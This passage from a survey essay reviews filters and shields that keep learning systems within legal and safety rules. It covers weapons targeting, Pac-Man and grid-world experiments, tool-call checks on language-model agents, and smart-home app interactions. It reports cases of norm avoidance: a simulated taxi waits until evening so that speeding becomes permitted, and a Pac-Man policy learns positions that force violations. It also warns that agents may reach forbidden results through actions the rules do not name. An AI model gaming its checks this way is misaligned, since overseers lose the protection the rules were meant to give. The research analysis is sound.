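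Schieman also considers the reply that a weapon only has to comply with the law, whether or not it follows rules in any deeper sense. He has some sympathy for this, but argues that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would learn at best something resembling the ban on targeting civilians, and that nobody could be confident it had learnt the right rule. Such machines also tend to fail in situations unlike their training. These are strong objections to relying on a trained policy, but they don't apply to a filter's rules, which state the ban explicitly in a form people can read. This part of his argument therefore favours filters, as long as there is some way to identify civilians for the filter.

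### Weighing harm against advantage

Some legal tests require weighing one good against another, though this is rare in traffic law. Prakken found that Dutch courts hardly ever deal with drivers who had to choose between victims. The closest case he mentions involved a driver who swerved to avoid a deer at night and hit another car. The courts are more interested in whether a driver took enough care to avoid such a situation. In the law of war, such weighing is unavoidable, because any attack that may harm civilians raises the question of proportionality.

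Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, propose a way to turn this question into a calculation. In their design, which starts from NATO's targeting procedure, learned components may recognise targets and predict the results of an attack, but explicit rules perform each legal test in a separate module. People can then see which test an attack failed. A commander can also use one module alone, for example to find the least harmful way to carry out an attack.

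For each possible attack, the system lists the results that have a reasonable chance of happening and gives each a score for military advantage and a score for its effect on civilians. It then calculates an expected score:

expected score = sum of (probability of each result × score of that result)

Expressed in terms of harm, the proportionality test is

expected civilian harm ≤ p × expected military advantage

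where p sets the point at which harm becomes excessive. Another test rejects a target if a different one offers comparable advantage with less harm. A third looks for the attack with the highest ratio of advantage to harm. The system also removes attacks that break weapons treaties or achieve too little of what the commander wants, and ranks the rest by military advantage. If no attack is left, no available attack meets both the law and the commander's goals.

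Suppose an attack on a fuel depot is worth 10 points of military advantage. It has an 80% chance of causing 2 points of civilian harm and a 20% chance of causing 12.

expected harm = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4

If p is 0.5, the limit is 5 points and the attack passes, but if p is 0.3, the limit is 3 points and it fails. The calculation is easy, but the law of war doesn't specify a value for p.

The scores also depend on comparisons between harms. Zurek and colleagues say that all commanders would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10, but that it is less clear whether the death of a health worker is worse than that of a farmer, or whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with people in it. Engineers could calculate the scores with a formula or train a system on people's ratings, but either way somebody has to make these comparisons, which the researchers call the key technical and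 moral challenge. They also assume a component that removes unlawful targets, although they accept that some of its work, such as recognising when a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, is still very difficult.

Using expected scores adds an assumption about risk. The attack on the depot has the same expected harm as an attack certain to cause 4 points of harm, so the test treats the two alike. A commander might reasonably refuse the depot attack because of the one-in-five chance of much greater harm.

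The arrangement of the tests can matter too. The model allows them to run in parallel. If the attack with the best ratio uses a banned weapon, the treaty test rejects it, while the minimisation test could reject all the others because their ratios are worse. The system would then find no lawful attack even if one existed. Engineers could avoid this by running the treaty test first.

The law allows some disagreement about proportionality, because the standard is whether a reasonable attacker could have reached the same judgement. A filter could therefore comply by using one reasonable scale and one reasonable value of p. But people would have to choose both before the attack, without seeing the situation, and any mistake would affect every weapon that used them. Zurek and colleagues leave open the option of having a commander assess the harm and advantage in each case, while the modules only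 run the tests. This seems much safer when there is time for it.

### Virtues as minimum levels

The proportionality test lets a large enough military advantage justify almost any harm. A different model, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Virtue ethics in autonomous agents*, prevents this kind of trade by setting minimum levels. In ethics, a virtue is an excellent trait of character. In the model, it is a set of thresholds for the values relevant to that trait, and an action satisfies the virtue only if it reaches every threshold:

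v(x) ≥ v_min, for every value v in the virtue

Here v(x) is the extent to which action x promotes the value v. An action is moral if it satisfies all the virtues, and the machine then takes the moral action it prefers.

Suppose a delivery robot meets someone in a wheelchair on a narrow pavement. Squeezing past scores 0.9 for safety, 0.3 for access and 1.0 for speed, for a total of 2.2. Waiting scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 2.0. A robot that added up the scores would squeeze past. If considerateness requires at least 0.8 for safety and 0.6 for access, the robot has to wait, however much time squeezing past would save.

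This model works as a filter, though it isn't called one. It could suit legal standards such as reasonable care, which also set a minimum that people must meet however efficient they are. But it needs similar judgements to the law-of-war model. Somebody has to decide that squeezing past scores 0.3 for access and that 0.6 is enough. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek agree that evaluating the options is the main challenge, and they ask whether it is feasible. People also have to declare the virtues in advance, because the machine doesn't learn them. The model is purely formal, with no experiments, and it doesn't settle what the machine should do when no action passes, though its designers suggest adding a rule for choosing the lesser evil.

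### Turning legal text into code

Somebody has to translate even a precise rule into a program. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, worked on rules 170 to 183 of the UK's Highway Code, which deal with junctions. They used Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can convert into the programming language Prolog. They want a single text that both people and vehicles can use, so that nobody has to maintain two versions.

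The Highway Code distinguishes rules with "MUST", which are legal requirements, from rules with "should", which describe good driving. Breaking a "should" rule is not an offence in itself, but courts may use it as evidence. Sartor and colleagues tested their rules in a simple simulation with three roads and two junctions. When a vehicle enters on red, a simulated camera reports it, and another program decides whether the violation deserves a penalty. The program penalises an ordinary car but not an ambulance.

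In December 2025, Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used such rules to check actions proposed by a machine-learning model, which makes their design a filter. They assume that the sensors are reliable and that the filter receives facts in a form like "there is a traffic light and its colour is red", so their design does not cover the step from sensor data to legal categories.

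Their sample code shows how conditions can be lost when rules are turned into code. Where a junction has both a stop sign and a solid white line, Rule 171 requires drivers to stop before crossing the line and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The coded version only requires the stop. Under Rule 170, a driver turning into or out of a road should give way to pedestrians crossing it. The coded version doesn't mention turning, so it applies to any vehicle at the junction. These are short illustrations from a proof of concept, and the researchers could add the missing conditions. But deciding what counts as a "safe gap" takes judgement, so it will be much harder to code than the white line. A filter would enforce the code with any such omissions, whoever was responsible for them.

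Sartor and Wyner also try to handle unforeseen exceptions. Since nobody can list every abnormal situation, they let the vehicle supply its own justification while driving, and a separate program evaluates it afterwards. In the sample code, any justification creates an exception to Rule 171. A vehicle rushing a patient to hospital has a justification, but in their framework a vehicle that is merely in a hurry could have one too. They limit the danger by making the vehicle follow the relevant rules when it detects someone it might hit.

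The vehicle also has a limited number of penalty points it can lose. If it has 12 points and would lose 3 for breaking a rule, it can break the rule, and its willingness to break another falls by a quarter. This is a fairly realistic model of some human drivers. But a filter that works this way loses the guarantee that was the main reason for having one, because the vehicle may break any rule if it has enough points left.

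Other researchers have kept stronger guarantees by encoding much less of the law. Sartor and Wyner mention work on overtaking and safe distances that uses formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof. They contrast this with broader sets of rules, where exceptions and vague terms cause more trouble. An engineer who wants a filter backed by a proof will probably have to start with a narrow set of rules.

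Translating laws into rules by hand is slow, and a company that sells cars abroad would have to do it for each country. In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) sketch a method that uses language models to extract rules from statutes. The method also uses legal decision paths, which are series of questions that lead to a legal outcome, and Bayesian networks, which calculate how likely one fact is given others. In their example, an autonomous car would use a section of the California Vehicle Code to decide whether to start its engine. In principle, a manufacturer could ship the same car to France, Australia and the United States and have it load the local law.

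They also mention software that keeps drones within permitted zones. Zones suit a filter unusually well because, once a law sets the boundary, the software only has to compare the drone's position with a map. But an exception for emergencies would bring back all the earlier difficulties.

Constant, Westermann and colleagues present their method as a proof of principle. Sartor and Wyner have not yet extracted performance figures from their simulations, and Sartor and colleagues would want human experts to verify any rules that software extracted. Such checking is sensible because the accuracy would have to be very high. If a code has 300 rules and a language model translates 99% of them correctly, three are wrong, and nobody knows which. Prakken suggests using court cases to generate test situations. This would help to find mistakes in rules already disputed in court, but someone would still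 have to check most of the translated rules line by line against the statute.

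## What happens when a learning system works under a filter

Even with a code that somebody has checked line by line, the number of violations can change as the machine learns and its policy changes. That number depends partly on how often the policy leads the machine into positions where every action breaks a norm, and on how often the machine attempts something the filter fails to recognise. The argument for an external filter holds that a changing policy makes no difference, because the filter checks the action and ignores how the policy chose it, but this is true only of the check itself.

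Most of the evidence comes from video games and small grid worlds, with norms that the researchers made up. These tests are very different from driving under traffic law, but they make it easy to apply the same filter to several policies and count the violations.

### One filter, several policies

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues ran the first tests of the normative supervisor in 2021, on the version of Pac-Man in which he must not eat ghosts. They compared two policies trained without the norm. The learner behind the "safe" policy could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoided both. The learner behind the "hungry" policy could tell them apart and ate the scared ones for points. In 100 games without the supervisor, the hungry Pac-Man ate 170 ghosts in total, won 87 games and averaged 1,504 points per game. In 100 games with the supervisor, he ate no ghosts, won 92 games and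 averaged 1,212 points.

A hundred games isn't many. If the filtered Pac-Man really broke the norm in two games out of every 100, a test of this length would still show no violations about 13% of the time. The team later trained the policies for longer and ran 1,000 games per test:

| Policy | Filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | off | 90.5% | 1,208 | about 67 |
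| Safe | on | 91.4% | 1,217 | about 20 |
| Hungry | off | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Hungry | on | 90.7% | 1,210 | about 43 |

The filter prevented more than 97% of the hungry policy's violations and hardly affected how often the policy won. The average score fell by 398 points, but about 340 of those were points for eating ghosts, which the norm was meant to take away. The rest of the game accounted for a loss of only about 58 points.

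The two filtered rows are the most relevant to a changing policy. With the same filter and norm, the hungry policy ate about twice as many ghosts as the safe one, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Nearly all the forced violations the team examined happened when the agent was between two scared ghosts. A policy that spends more time near scared ghosts will end up in that position more often, whatever the filter does.

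Learning can also reduce violations. In a variant where only the blue ghost was off limits, a lightly trained Pac-Man agent ate one blue ghost in 100 games. After more training under the same norms, it ate none in 1,000. The researchers think it had stopped visiting a dead end that contained no food. This was a lucky side effect of learning to play better, since its training included no information about the legal risk of the dead end.

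Another test suggests the opposite. The researchers added a permission under which, once Pac-Man had eaten one ghost, he could eat as many as he liked for the rest of the game. He broke the norm in 55 games out of 1,000 and ate 97 ghosts. Under a narrower permission, which covered only ghosts of the same colour as the first, there were 57 violations. According to the researchers, a forced violation now led to further points, so the learner came to favour positions where violations were unavoidable. If they are right, a policy can learn to get round a filter that is working as designed by reaching positions where no lawful action is available.

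The numbers are too small to establish this. The gap between 55 violations and 43 is about what random variation between two runs would produce, and both permissions together don't change that much. But the explanation is plausible, because a learner will generally do what earns it points. The researchers suggest withholding any points that result from a violation. This requires connecting the filter to the training, so the policy would no longer be entirely separate from the law.

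### When the filter and the policy disagree

Performance drops much more when a norm blocks something the policy relies on. In one test, a norm barred Pac-Man from entering the squares with the power pellets, which he doesn't need to win. He ate no ghosts, but he won only 13.9% of his games, and his average score fell to 28.

Part of the reason is that Pac-Man would not escape through a pellet's square even when a ghost was about to catch him. The other part is that the policy kept choosing the blocked direction. The filter then passed the policy's second choice, which was sometimes to stand still. Because the situation had not changed, the policy chose the blocked direction again at the next step, and Pac-Man stayed where he was until the ghosts moved or caught him. A delivery robot could get stuck in the same way at a street that has just been closed to robots.

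*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* reports a similar loss in tests on a grid of 15 squares. Under the filter, the ordinary learner's share of games won fell from 68.5% to 46.6%, and its average score fell from 442 to 25. Eating ghosts was worth at most 170 points a game on average, so most of the drop in score came from playing badly under the filter.

In the larger maze, Pac-Man committed 43 violations in 1,000 games with the filter alone, 34 with penalty training alone, and 21 with both. Neufeld concludes that the penalties worked better than the filter, but the difference between 34 and 43 is too small to show this. The evidence for combining them is stronger. Combining them only slightly lowered Pac-Man's win rate, from 91.1% under the filter alone to 90.4%.

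Penalties did worse when the norms were more detailed. In the test that allowed eating only blue ghosts, a penalised learner that could see the colours still ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games, while the filter let through none.

Each of these violation rates applies to a particular policy in a particular maze. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor with a different reasoning program, tested over 1,000 games. The ghosts could move in many ways across those games, but every game had the same initial state, so the results are weaker evidence about a machine that starts each day somewhere new.

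### Shields during training

The Pac-Man filter mostly corrected policies that had learned to do something else. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues set the more ambitious goal of making the machine obey its safety rule both during and after training, however slowly it learned. They rely mainly on a proof to show that their method achieves this. Obeying the rule during training matters for a robot that learns on a real pavement, where its early mistakes affect people.

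The more recent *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shields of different strictness with ordinary training. In one task, an agent has to cross a grid without slipping into lava. At every step, the shield runs before the agent chooses. Each result for this task is the average of five runs.

The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept having accidents throughout. Anyone who looked only at its reward would have thought it had learned the task properly. A shield with a threshold presumably allows actions whose risk is low enough, so accidents are rare but still possible.

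In another grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shield was designed for an opponent that always makes the move worst for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and kept earning little reward. Here the shield improved performance, apparently because the agent could learn the task without also having to learn by trial and error how to escape.

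These results support shields, but the comparison favours them in two ways. The shield contains a model of the grid, so the shielded agent starts with knowledge that the unshielded agent has to discover. The rules also help the agent reach its goal, because it would fail if it fell into lava or got caught. Many laws are more like the ban on eating ghosts, which lowered Pac-Man's score. A delivery robot saves time by crossing on red, so a filter that stops it from doing so will make it slower however well it learns.

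### What the learner takes from a blocked action

When a filter replaces one action with another, someone has to decide which of the two the system should learn from. That choice determines whether the system learns to comply or keeps relying on the filter to correct it.

A common learning rule moves the old estimate of an action part of the way towards the latest result:

new Q = old Q + α × (result − old Q)

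The result is the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next, and α sets how far the estimate moves toward that result. In the red-light example, suppose α is 0.5 and the robot's estimated values are 6 for crossing, 5 for driving to the next crossing and 4 for waiting. The robot chooses to cross, but the filter makes it wait.

Suppose the engineers record the result under the action the robot chose. The robot's estimate for crossing falls from 6 to 5, and after a second blocked attempt to 4.5. Driving on is now the best option, so the robot drives on. It has learned only that trying to cross ends in a wait, not that crossing on red is forbidden. If somebody removes the filter, a single successful crossing raises the estimate from 4.5 to 5.25, and crossing is the best option again.

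The result is different if the filter picks the best lawful replacement. The robot chooses to cross, the filter sends it to the next crossing, and the result is worth 5. The estimate for crossing falls to 5.5, then 5.25, and keeps approaching 5 without going below it. A more helpful filter can thus easily lead to less learning, because the robot never learns to prefer the lawful choice and the filter has to correct it every time.

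If the engineers record the result under the replacement action, the robot learns more about waiting, but its estimate for crossing stays at 6. A robot that learned to cross on red before it got the filter would therefore keep trying indefinitely. The engineers could also record a penalty for each blocked attempt. With a penalty of 20 points, one attempt lowers the estimate from 6 to −7, and the robot stops trying.

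If the filter runs before the choice, as in the lava grid, the robot never attempts the forbidden action. Its estimate for that action changes only if the robot learns something about similar actions. For example, what it learns from crossing on green could make crossing on red look attractive, because the two actions are similar.

### Taking the filter away

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the clearest evidence that learners come to rely on a shield. In its experiments, agents learned to play a game against an enemy snake, with rewards that encouraged them to cut off their opponent. Some agents learned with a shield and others without one, and some of the shielded agents also lost 100 points for each blocked action.

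During training, every shielded agent did better than the unshielded one. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers switched the shield off and had the current policy play 1,000 games. In these tests, the agent that had trained without a shield was better at avoiding safety violations, and at the end of training it also outperformed all the others. Even the agents that had lost 100 points for each blocked action hadn't learned safety as well.

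This failure is surprising because a penalty of that size ought to discourage the attempts. Perhaps the shield keeps the agent away from the most dangerous positions, so it gets little practice at handling them. When the shield is gone, the agent reaches those positions for the first time. Whatever the cause, a penalty for blocked attempts isn't a reliable substitute for experience of what the filter prevents.

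*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also warns against switching a shield off suddenly, because the agent becomes too dependent on it. The paper proposes phasing the shield out by making it active at each step with a probability that falls over time. The agent then experiences the consequences of any forbidden action that gets through.

This method allows real violations. Suppose p falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 trips, and the robot attempts one forbidden action per trip. If it learned nothing, about 500 violations would get through. It should learn something, so the number would be lower, but not zero. The researchers recommend fading for shields that are stricter than necessary, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety. A legal filter on a public road is a poor candidate, though engineers could fade it out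 in a simulator.

Even when nobody intends to remove the filter, relying on it is a problem if it is imperfect. Suppose it misses 1% of forbidden attempts. A policy that makes 1,000 such attempts a month will break the law about 10 times a month, while one that has learned to make only 10 will break it about once every 10 months. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, so an engineer who wants few violations also has to count the blocked attempts. Under the 2017 proposal, the programmer would get an alert after each block, which would at least make this count possible.

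The best compromise may be to train the policy in simulation, with penalties for its mistakes and no filter, and turn the filter on before the machine is used around the public. The combined Pac-Man learner worked roughly this way and did well. Basing the penalties on the filter's norms should also reduce the conflict between the filter and a policy trained without it, as long as the simulator is realistic enough.

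### The taxi that waited for evening

The tests so far mostly used simple bans. Alcaraz, however, tested his π-NoCCHIO design on a simulated taxi whose rules have exceptions, which give a learner more options. The taxi learns from a signal that marks each violation, rather than having a filter block its actions, and it gives that signal priority over its ordinary reward.

The taxi moves around a grid of 100 squares, picks up one of two passengers and drives to a building. It must not drive on the pavement, exceed the speed limit or stop on the road. However, a taxi in service may stop on the road if there is no parking space nearby, and a taxi running late may speed. The rules resemble traffic law, but Alcaraz wrote them for the experiment.

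After two million training steps, the taxi had learned to avoid violations. It scored 77 of the 79 points possible without breaking a norm. It lost two points because its clock advanced only every five steps, so it couldn't detect exactly when the morning ended and took a step back instead of picking up its passenger. In another version, the program switched off the exception for lateness at random, with 10% probability, to imitate a person intervening. The taxi learned to comply with this too. Alcaraz judged the final behaviour from a separate run of the trained taxi, so these results show that the design can work but give little idea of how often it would fail.

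Alcaraz made a small change to the scoring, removing the penalty for time before the taxi had a passenger, and the taxi behaved more strangely. It waited until evening, when the rules counted a taxi with a passenger as late, and then drove fast. It earned the highest possible score, 140.5 points, without committing a violation.

A filter with the same rules would have approved every step, because waiting was lawful and so was speeding when late. The code hadn't changed and the filter would have made no mistake, but the speed limit no longer had its intended effect. Norm avoidance of this kind is probably the most serious problem for the claim that a fixed filter keeps a changing policy lawful.

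Alcaraz's remedy is to record who caused the exception. His example is a tram that may speed only when it is behind schedule. If it waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds to make up the time, it has caused the delay that permits it to speed. He defines an agent as responsible for disabling a norm if another available action would have made the norm more likely to stay in force. The learner's first priority is then to avoid violations, its second is to avoid taking advantage of norms it has disabled, and its last is to pursue its reward.

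This seems sensible, but it is hard to add to a filter that checks one action at a time. The filter would need a record of the tram's earlier actions and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. It would also need information about the tram's goals, because waiting at a busy stop can be a good way to serve more people. Alcaraz would accept the resulting exception if the tram had a legitimate goal that it couldn't reach by other lawful means.

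### Lawful now, unlawful later

Alcaraz also argues that the normative supervisor may permit an action that later makes a violation unavoidable, because it doesn't learn from the consequences of what it permits. He bases this on the supervisor's design, and his taxi tests don't measure it. But the forced violations in the Pac-Man tests support him, since each followed a series of moves the supervisor had allowed.

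He makes a related point about another design without a learning phase. Sometimes a small violation now is better because avoiding it leads to a worse one later. Suppose a delivery robot could get out of a crowd by rolling over the edge of a flower bed, which a by-law forbids. If it obeys, the crowd pushes it in front of a fire exit, where it gets stuck. A filter that checks one step at a time will block the route over the flower bed, so the robot will end up at the fire exit. Look-ahead could predict the problem, but a filter that deletes every unlawful action would still block that route. It would also need a rule that allows a smaller violation to prevent a larger one.

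When no lawful action is left, the policy has to choose among unlawful ones. Alcaraz points out that a policy trained only on rewards has never learned to predict future violations, so it may choose badly. The supervisor's count of broken norms helps with the current step, but when two actions break the same number of norms, the count doesn't show which will lead to more violations later.

The supervisor's lead designer has meanwhile continued to develop training methods. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) train neural networks with punishments, each attached to an explicit description of a violation. These networks can handle more situations than the tables in the earlier tests. They also warn against giving one norm absolute priority, which kept Pac-Man at his starting position. If every course of action carries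 some risk of breaking that norm, the learner may neglect all the other norms and its task. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler would let a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight loss on a major one.

That is a reasonable way to train a policy, but a court might not accept it as a reading of the law. This is another reason to keep a filter for the rules that nobody should trade away. Neufeld and colleagues still use Pac-Man, in a maze of 5 by 18 squares. They also assume that something else, such as a program that recognises objects in images, supplies the facts about each situation, so we can learn little from their results about errors that come from sensors.

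### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools. It writes the name of a function and the values to use, and other software carries out the call. This is an obvious place for a filter, because a program can read every call. Suppose a shop's agent handles complaints and can issue refunds. A filter could block any refund above £200 unless the shop's records show a manager's approval.

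This check applies a fixed rule. It compares a number and looks up a record, so it adds very little delay and gives the same answer every time. AgentSpec, a rule language from 2025, is designed for such checks. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to test and the response, such as stopping the action or asking the user.

Other rules depend on meaning. If the agent must not reveal one customer's personal details to another, another language model can read its emails and decide what they reveal. ShieldAgent, also from 2025, uses a model to extract rules from policy documents and check another agent's actions against them. Such a checker can recognise wording that no drafter foresaw, but it takes longer and can misjudge cases that a person would find easy. If its developers replace the underlying model, the shop has to test the filter again, even if the written rules haven't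 changed.

Wrongly blocked actions are a bigger problem for these agents than the error rate for a single call suggests. Suppose a checker wrongly blocks 2% of lawful calls, and a typical task takes 20 calls. The chance that a lawful task gets through without a wrong block is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about a third of lawful tasks run into at least one. To bring that down to 2%, the checker would have to be wrong about only one lawful call in a thousand. Delay adds up in the same way. A check that takes one second adds 20 seconds to the task, which is fine for a refund but not for a conversation on the phone.

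Fixed rules block lawful actions too. If a manager approves a refund in person and nobody records it, the filter will stop the payment. These mistakes are easier to fix than a model's, because the shop can see which condition failed and correct the record or the rule. When a model wrongly blocks an email, the shop may have only the model's own explanation of why.

The refund limit is company policy, while the rule about personal details may also be a legal duty. The shop can define its own policy so that a program can apply it, but a good test result on such rules doesn't show that the filter would do as well on a statute with terms like "reasonable". None of the games and grids above used a statute either.

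A language-model agent also learns something different from a blocked call than Pac-Man did. The filter can return a reason that the agent can use straight away. If the reason is a missing approval, the agent can ask a manager and try again, so it is less likely to repeat the blocked call until somebody intervenes. But the message affects only the current task unless the agent saves it. The model itself hasn't changed, so the agent may attempt the same refund tomorrow. If developers later train the model on records of these tasks, they will have to decide whether to reward the blocked attempt, the lawful alternative or both, as the engineers did with the robot at the kerb.

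Capable agents may also reach a forbidden result through actions that the rules do not name. These actions won't appear in a log of blocked calls, so the shop also has to check what happened to its customers' money and data. It should repeat this check whenever the developers update the model, because the filter may not work as well with the new policy as it did with the old one.

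## Whether filters work across connected devices

A shop can retest its own agent after every update, but it can't test all the machines that other people run alongside that agent. Lumbreras's argument about online updates doesn't settle whether checking each device separately keeps the whole group within the law.

Suppose a block of flats has ten car chargers on one supply line. The safety rules allow 50 kW on the line, and each charger has a filter that limits it to 7 kW. When ten residents plug in their cars at six in the evening, each filter approves 7 kW, so together the chargers draw 70 kW. This exceeds the line's limit even though every filter worked correctly, because none of them checks the total.

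If pᵢ is the power that charger i draws, the two rules are

pᵢ ≤ 7, for each charger

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ ≤ 50

A charger's filter can check the first rule with its own meter, but compliance with the second also depends on how much power the other nine chargers are drawing. If six are already running at full power, a seventh may lawfully join them, bringing the total to 49 kW. An eighth would then break the rule, even though it would draw the same power as each of the other seven.

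### Where to put the filter

The simplest solution is to keep a filter in each charger and lower its limit to 50/10 = 5 kW. The engineers need to know only the line's capacity and the number of chargers, and a lost connection makes no difference because the filters don't use one. But a resident who charges alone at night and needs 35 kWh now waits seven hours instead of five, while most of the line's capacity goes unused. If the building adds two more chargers with the same limit, the total can reach 60 kW, so somebody has to lower the limit on all twelve to about 4.2 kW.

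A shared filter at a hub can use the line better. Each charger sends the hub a request, and the hub adds up what it has approved. Four cars can then have 7 kW each, while ten get 5 kW each. The hub has to reserve the power as soon as it approves a request. Suppose six chargers are drawing 42 kW and two more request 7 kW each at once. If the hub compares each request with the measured load, 8 kW appears free both times, so it approves both and the load rises to 56 kW, 6 kW over the limit. If it subtracts the first approval before checking the second, the last charger gets only 1 kW.

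When the hub fails, each charger needs a fallback action it can carry out alone. Charging at 5 kW works, because ten chargers then draw exactly 50 kW. Under the 2017 proposal, the chargers would have to stop, which is also safe for the line but could leave ten people with flat batteries in the morning.

A single charger that loses contact while drawing 7 kW is harder to deal with. The hub can't signal it to draw less, so each approval should expire, say after 60 seconds, unless the hub renews it. The hub has to reserve 7 kW for the missing charger until the approval expires and 5 kW afterwards, even if its car has left. If three chargers have been out of contact for more than 60 seconds, the hub has 35 kW to share among the other seven.

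The chargers could also transfer parts of their allowances to each other. Each starts with 5 kW, so a charger with no car could transfer 2 kW to its neighbour, which could then charge at 7 kW. The total stays within 50 kW if the sender lowers its own limit before sending the message and the receiver raises its limit only after the message arrives. If the message is lost, 2 kW goes unused but the line is safe. No charger needs to track the total. But if the connection fails after a transfer, the sender stays at 3 kW until the transfer expires, and the receiver must return to 5 kW before the sender does. Their clocks therefore have to agree, or the sender has to wait a little longer.

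For one building with one owner, a hub with a 5 kW fallback seems best. Negotiation makes more sense when nobody owns a hub that all the devices would accept, as with delivery robots from a dozen shops on the same pavement. But it relies on every device keeping to its allowance. If one charger draws 7 kW without a transfer, the others cannot detect it unless something measures the whole line.

A circuit breaker measures the whole line and needs no messages. It also cuts off all ten cars when it trips, so it is a useful last defence but a poor way to share power. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (Loke, 2019) reviews proposals for everyday objects that have sensors and network connections and can act on their surroundings. One proposal, "enveloping", means fitting devices to the limits of a prepared environment, and a breaker on the line is arguably an example.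 Others include programming ethical rules into devices, making algorithms open to inspection, testing their behaviour from outside, algorithmic social contracts, and codes of ethics for developers. Loke suggests combining several.

That advice is sensible but leaves open who should check the total. The published version, *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet of Things* (2021), asks developers to consider that the physical actions of several devices could interfere with one another. A code of ethics for each device's developer would not be enough, since every developer could follow it and the chargers would still overload the line.

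### Facts from another device

The accuracy of the hub's sum depends on the readings it receives, and many legal rules depend on facts that another device detects first. For example, a delivery robot may have to stay out of a street when a fire engine is coming, but the nearest device that can detect the fire engine may be a traffic light two streets away.

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) describes Edge SkillGuard, a filter for AI agents that control physical devices. Its rules can test live readings from elsewhere, but the filter checks each sender's identity and disregards any reading whose "freshness window" has passed.

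A longer window means the robot waits less often but may act on older readings. Suppose the traffic light sends a message every 10 seconds and 5% of messages are lost at random. With a window just over 10 seconds, the robot has no valid reading 5% of the time and has to wait. With a window just over 20 seconds, it has to wait only when two messages in a row are lost, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. But a reading can now be 20 seconds old, and a fire engine at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time.

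Checking the sender keeps a filter from accepting an outsider's false report that a street is clear. It doesn't help if the real traffic light has a broken sensor, because the false reading then comes from the right device, and a filter that relies on other devices' data will accept it.

### Enforcing rules in connected homes

Connected homes are a good place to test filters on interacting devices, because people install apps that different developers never designed to work together. The rules in these tests mostly cover safety and privacy, and the researchers wrote them as software policies instead of taking them from statutes.

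*IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) gives an example of three apps that each do what the user wanted but together unlock an empty house. The first turns the lights on and off while the user is on holiday, to deter burglars by making the home look occupied. The second responds to the living-room light by setting the house to "home" mode. The third responds to "home" mode by turning on the heater and the slow cooker and unlocking the patio door.

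IoTGuard adds code to every app. Before the app acts, this code sends the event and the proposed action to a server in the home. The server keeps a graph of the states the apps have produced and the actions that led to them, and it joins the graphs of apps that share a device or an event. It then checks whether the graph leads to a state that a policy forbids, such as an unlocked door when nobody is home, and sends the app its approval or rejection. *VetIoT* (2023), which rebuilt the system independently, explains that the server removes a rejected action from the graph. Otherwise, later checks would include an action that never happened.

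Celik and colleagues first tried IoTGuard on 20 apps they had deliberately made faulty, and it caught all 12 violations. Then they ran 65 market apps in a simulated home with 29 devices, and IoTGuard blocked 16 unsafe or unwanted states in 11 of the apps. It added 17.3% to the running time of a single app and 19.8% when five apps interacted.

The delay is acceptable for a lamp or a door, and the market test shows that apps people can install cause such problems. The detection result is weaker because a system that missed one violation in five would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time, and a count of blocked states doesn't show how many others got through.

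IoTGuard also needs the source code of every app, so an app without the added code can act unchecked. *MAVERICK* (2023) moves the check into a mediator outside the apps and the home platform, which is closer to the filter Lumbreras proposed. The mediator keeps its own copy of every device's state and updates it from the devices' messages. If a lock's message arrives late, the copy is out of date, and the mediator may approve an action it should have blocked.

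Some devices interact without exchanging messages. For example, one app might turn on a heater, and another might open the windows when the room gets hot. The heater app can then leave the house open to a burglar by warming the room, without ever contacting the window app. Ding, Hu and Cheng designed a system called IoTSafe to capture physical interactions like this, which an attacker could also trigger deliberately. A filter can predict them only if it has some model of how the devices affect the room.

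More recent work deals with larger combinations. *SHACR* (2026) describes a flat with three rules. One schedules cleaning, one infers from a motion sensor that somebody is present, and one unlocks the front door for them during the day. A resident who read each rule separately would find nothing wrong, but the cleaning sets off the motion sensor, so the front door unlocks.

One remedy is to check the rules together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Among 500 routines, there are 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. *Knox* (2026) checks for conflicts among any number of routines, each of which is a list of commands to devices. With 50 routines, it took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.66 seconds for an earlier program called TapChecker. With 500, it took about 0.24 seconds, compared with 69 seconds. For the comparison, *Knox* extended TapChecker, which originally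 considered only pairs, to groups of three.

Any two of the chargers draw 14 kW and any three draw 21 kW, so a program that checked only pairs and triples would approve them all, even though groups of eight or more violate the limit. When the limit is on a total, adding up the load is much easier than searching through groups, but this works only if somebody has already identified the total as the thing to limit.

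Knox's times are encouraging for homes, but its simulated Home Assistant room had only seven devices, five routines and two safety rules. A quarter-second delay would matter more in a moving car.

### When devices have different rules

All of these systems depend on devices having the right rules, which is hard to ensure over many years. Loke points out that connected devices may stay in a building or street light for a long time, so their owners need to update them over the internet. During an update, some devices have the new rules while others still have the old ones.

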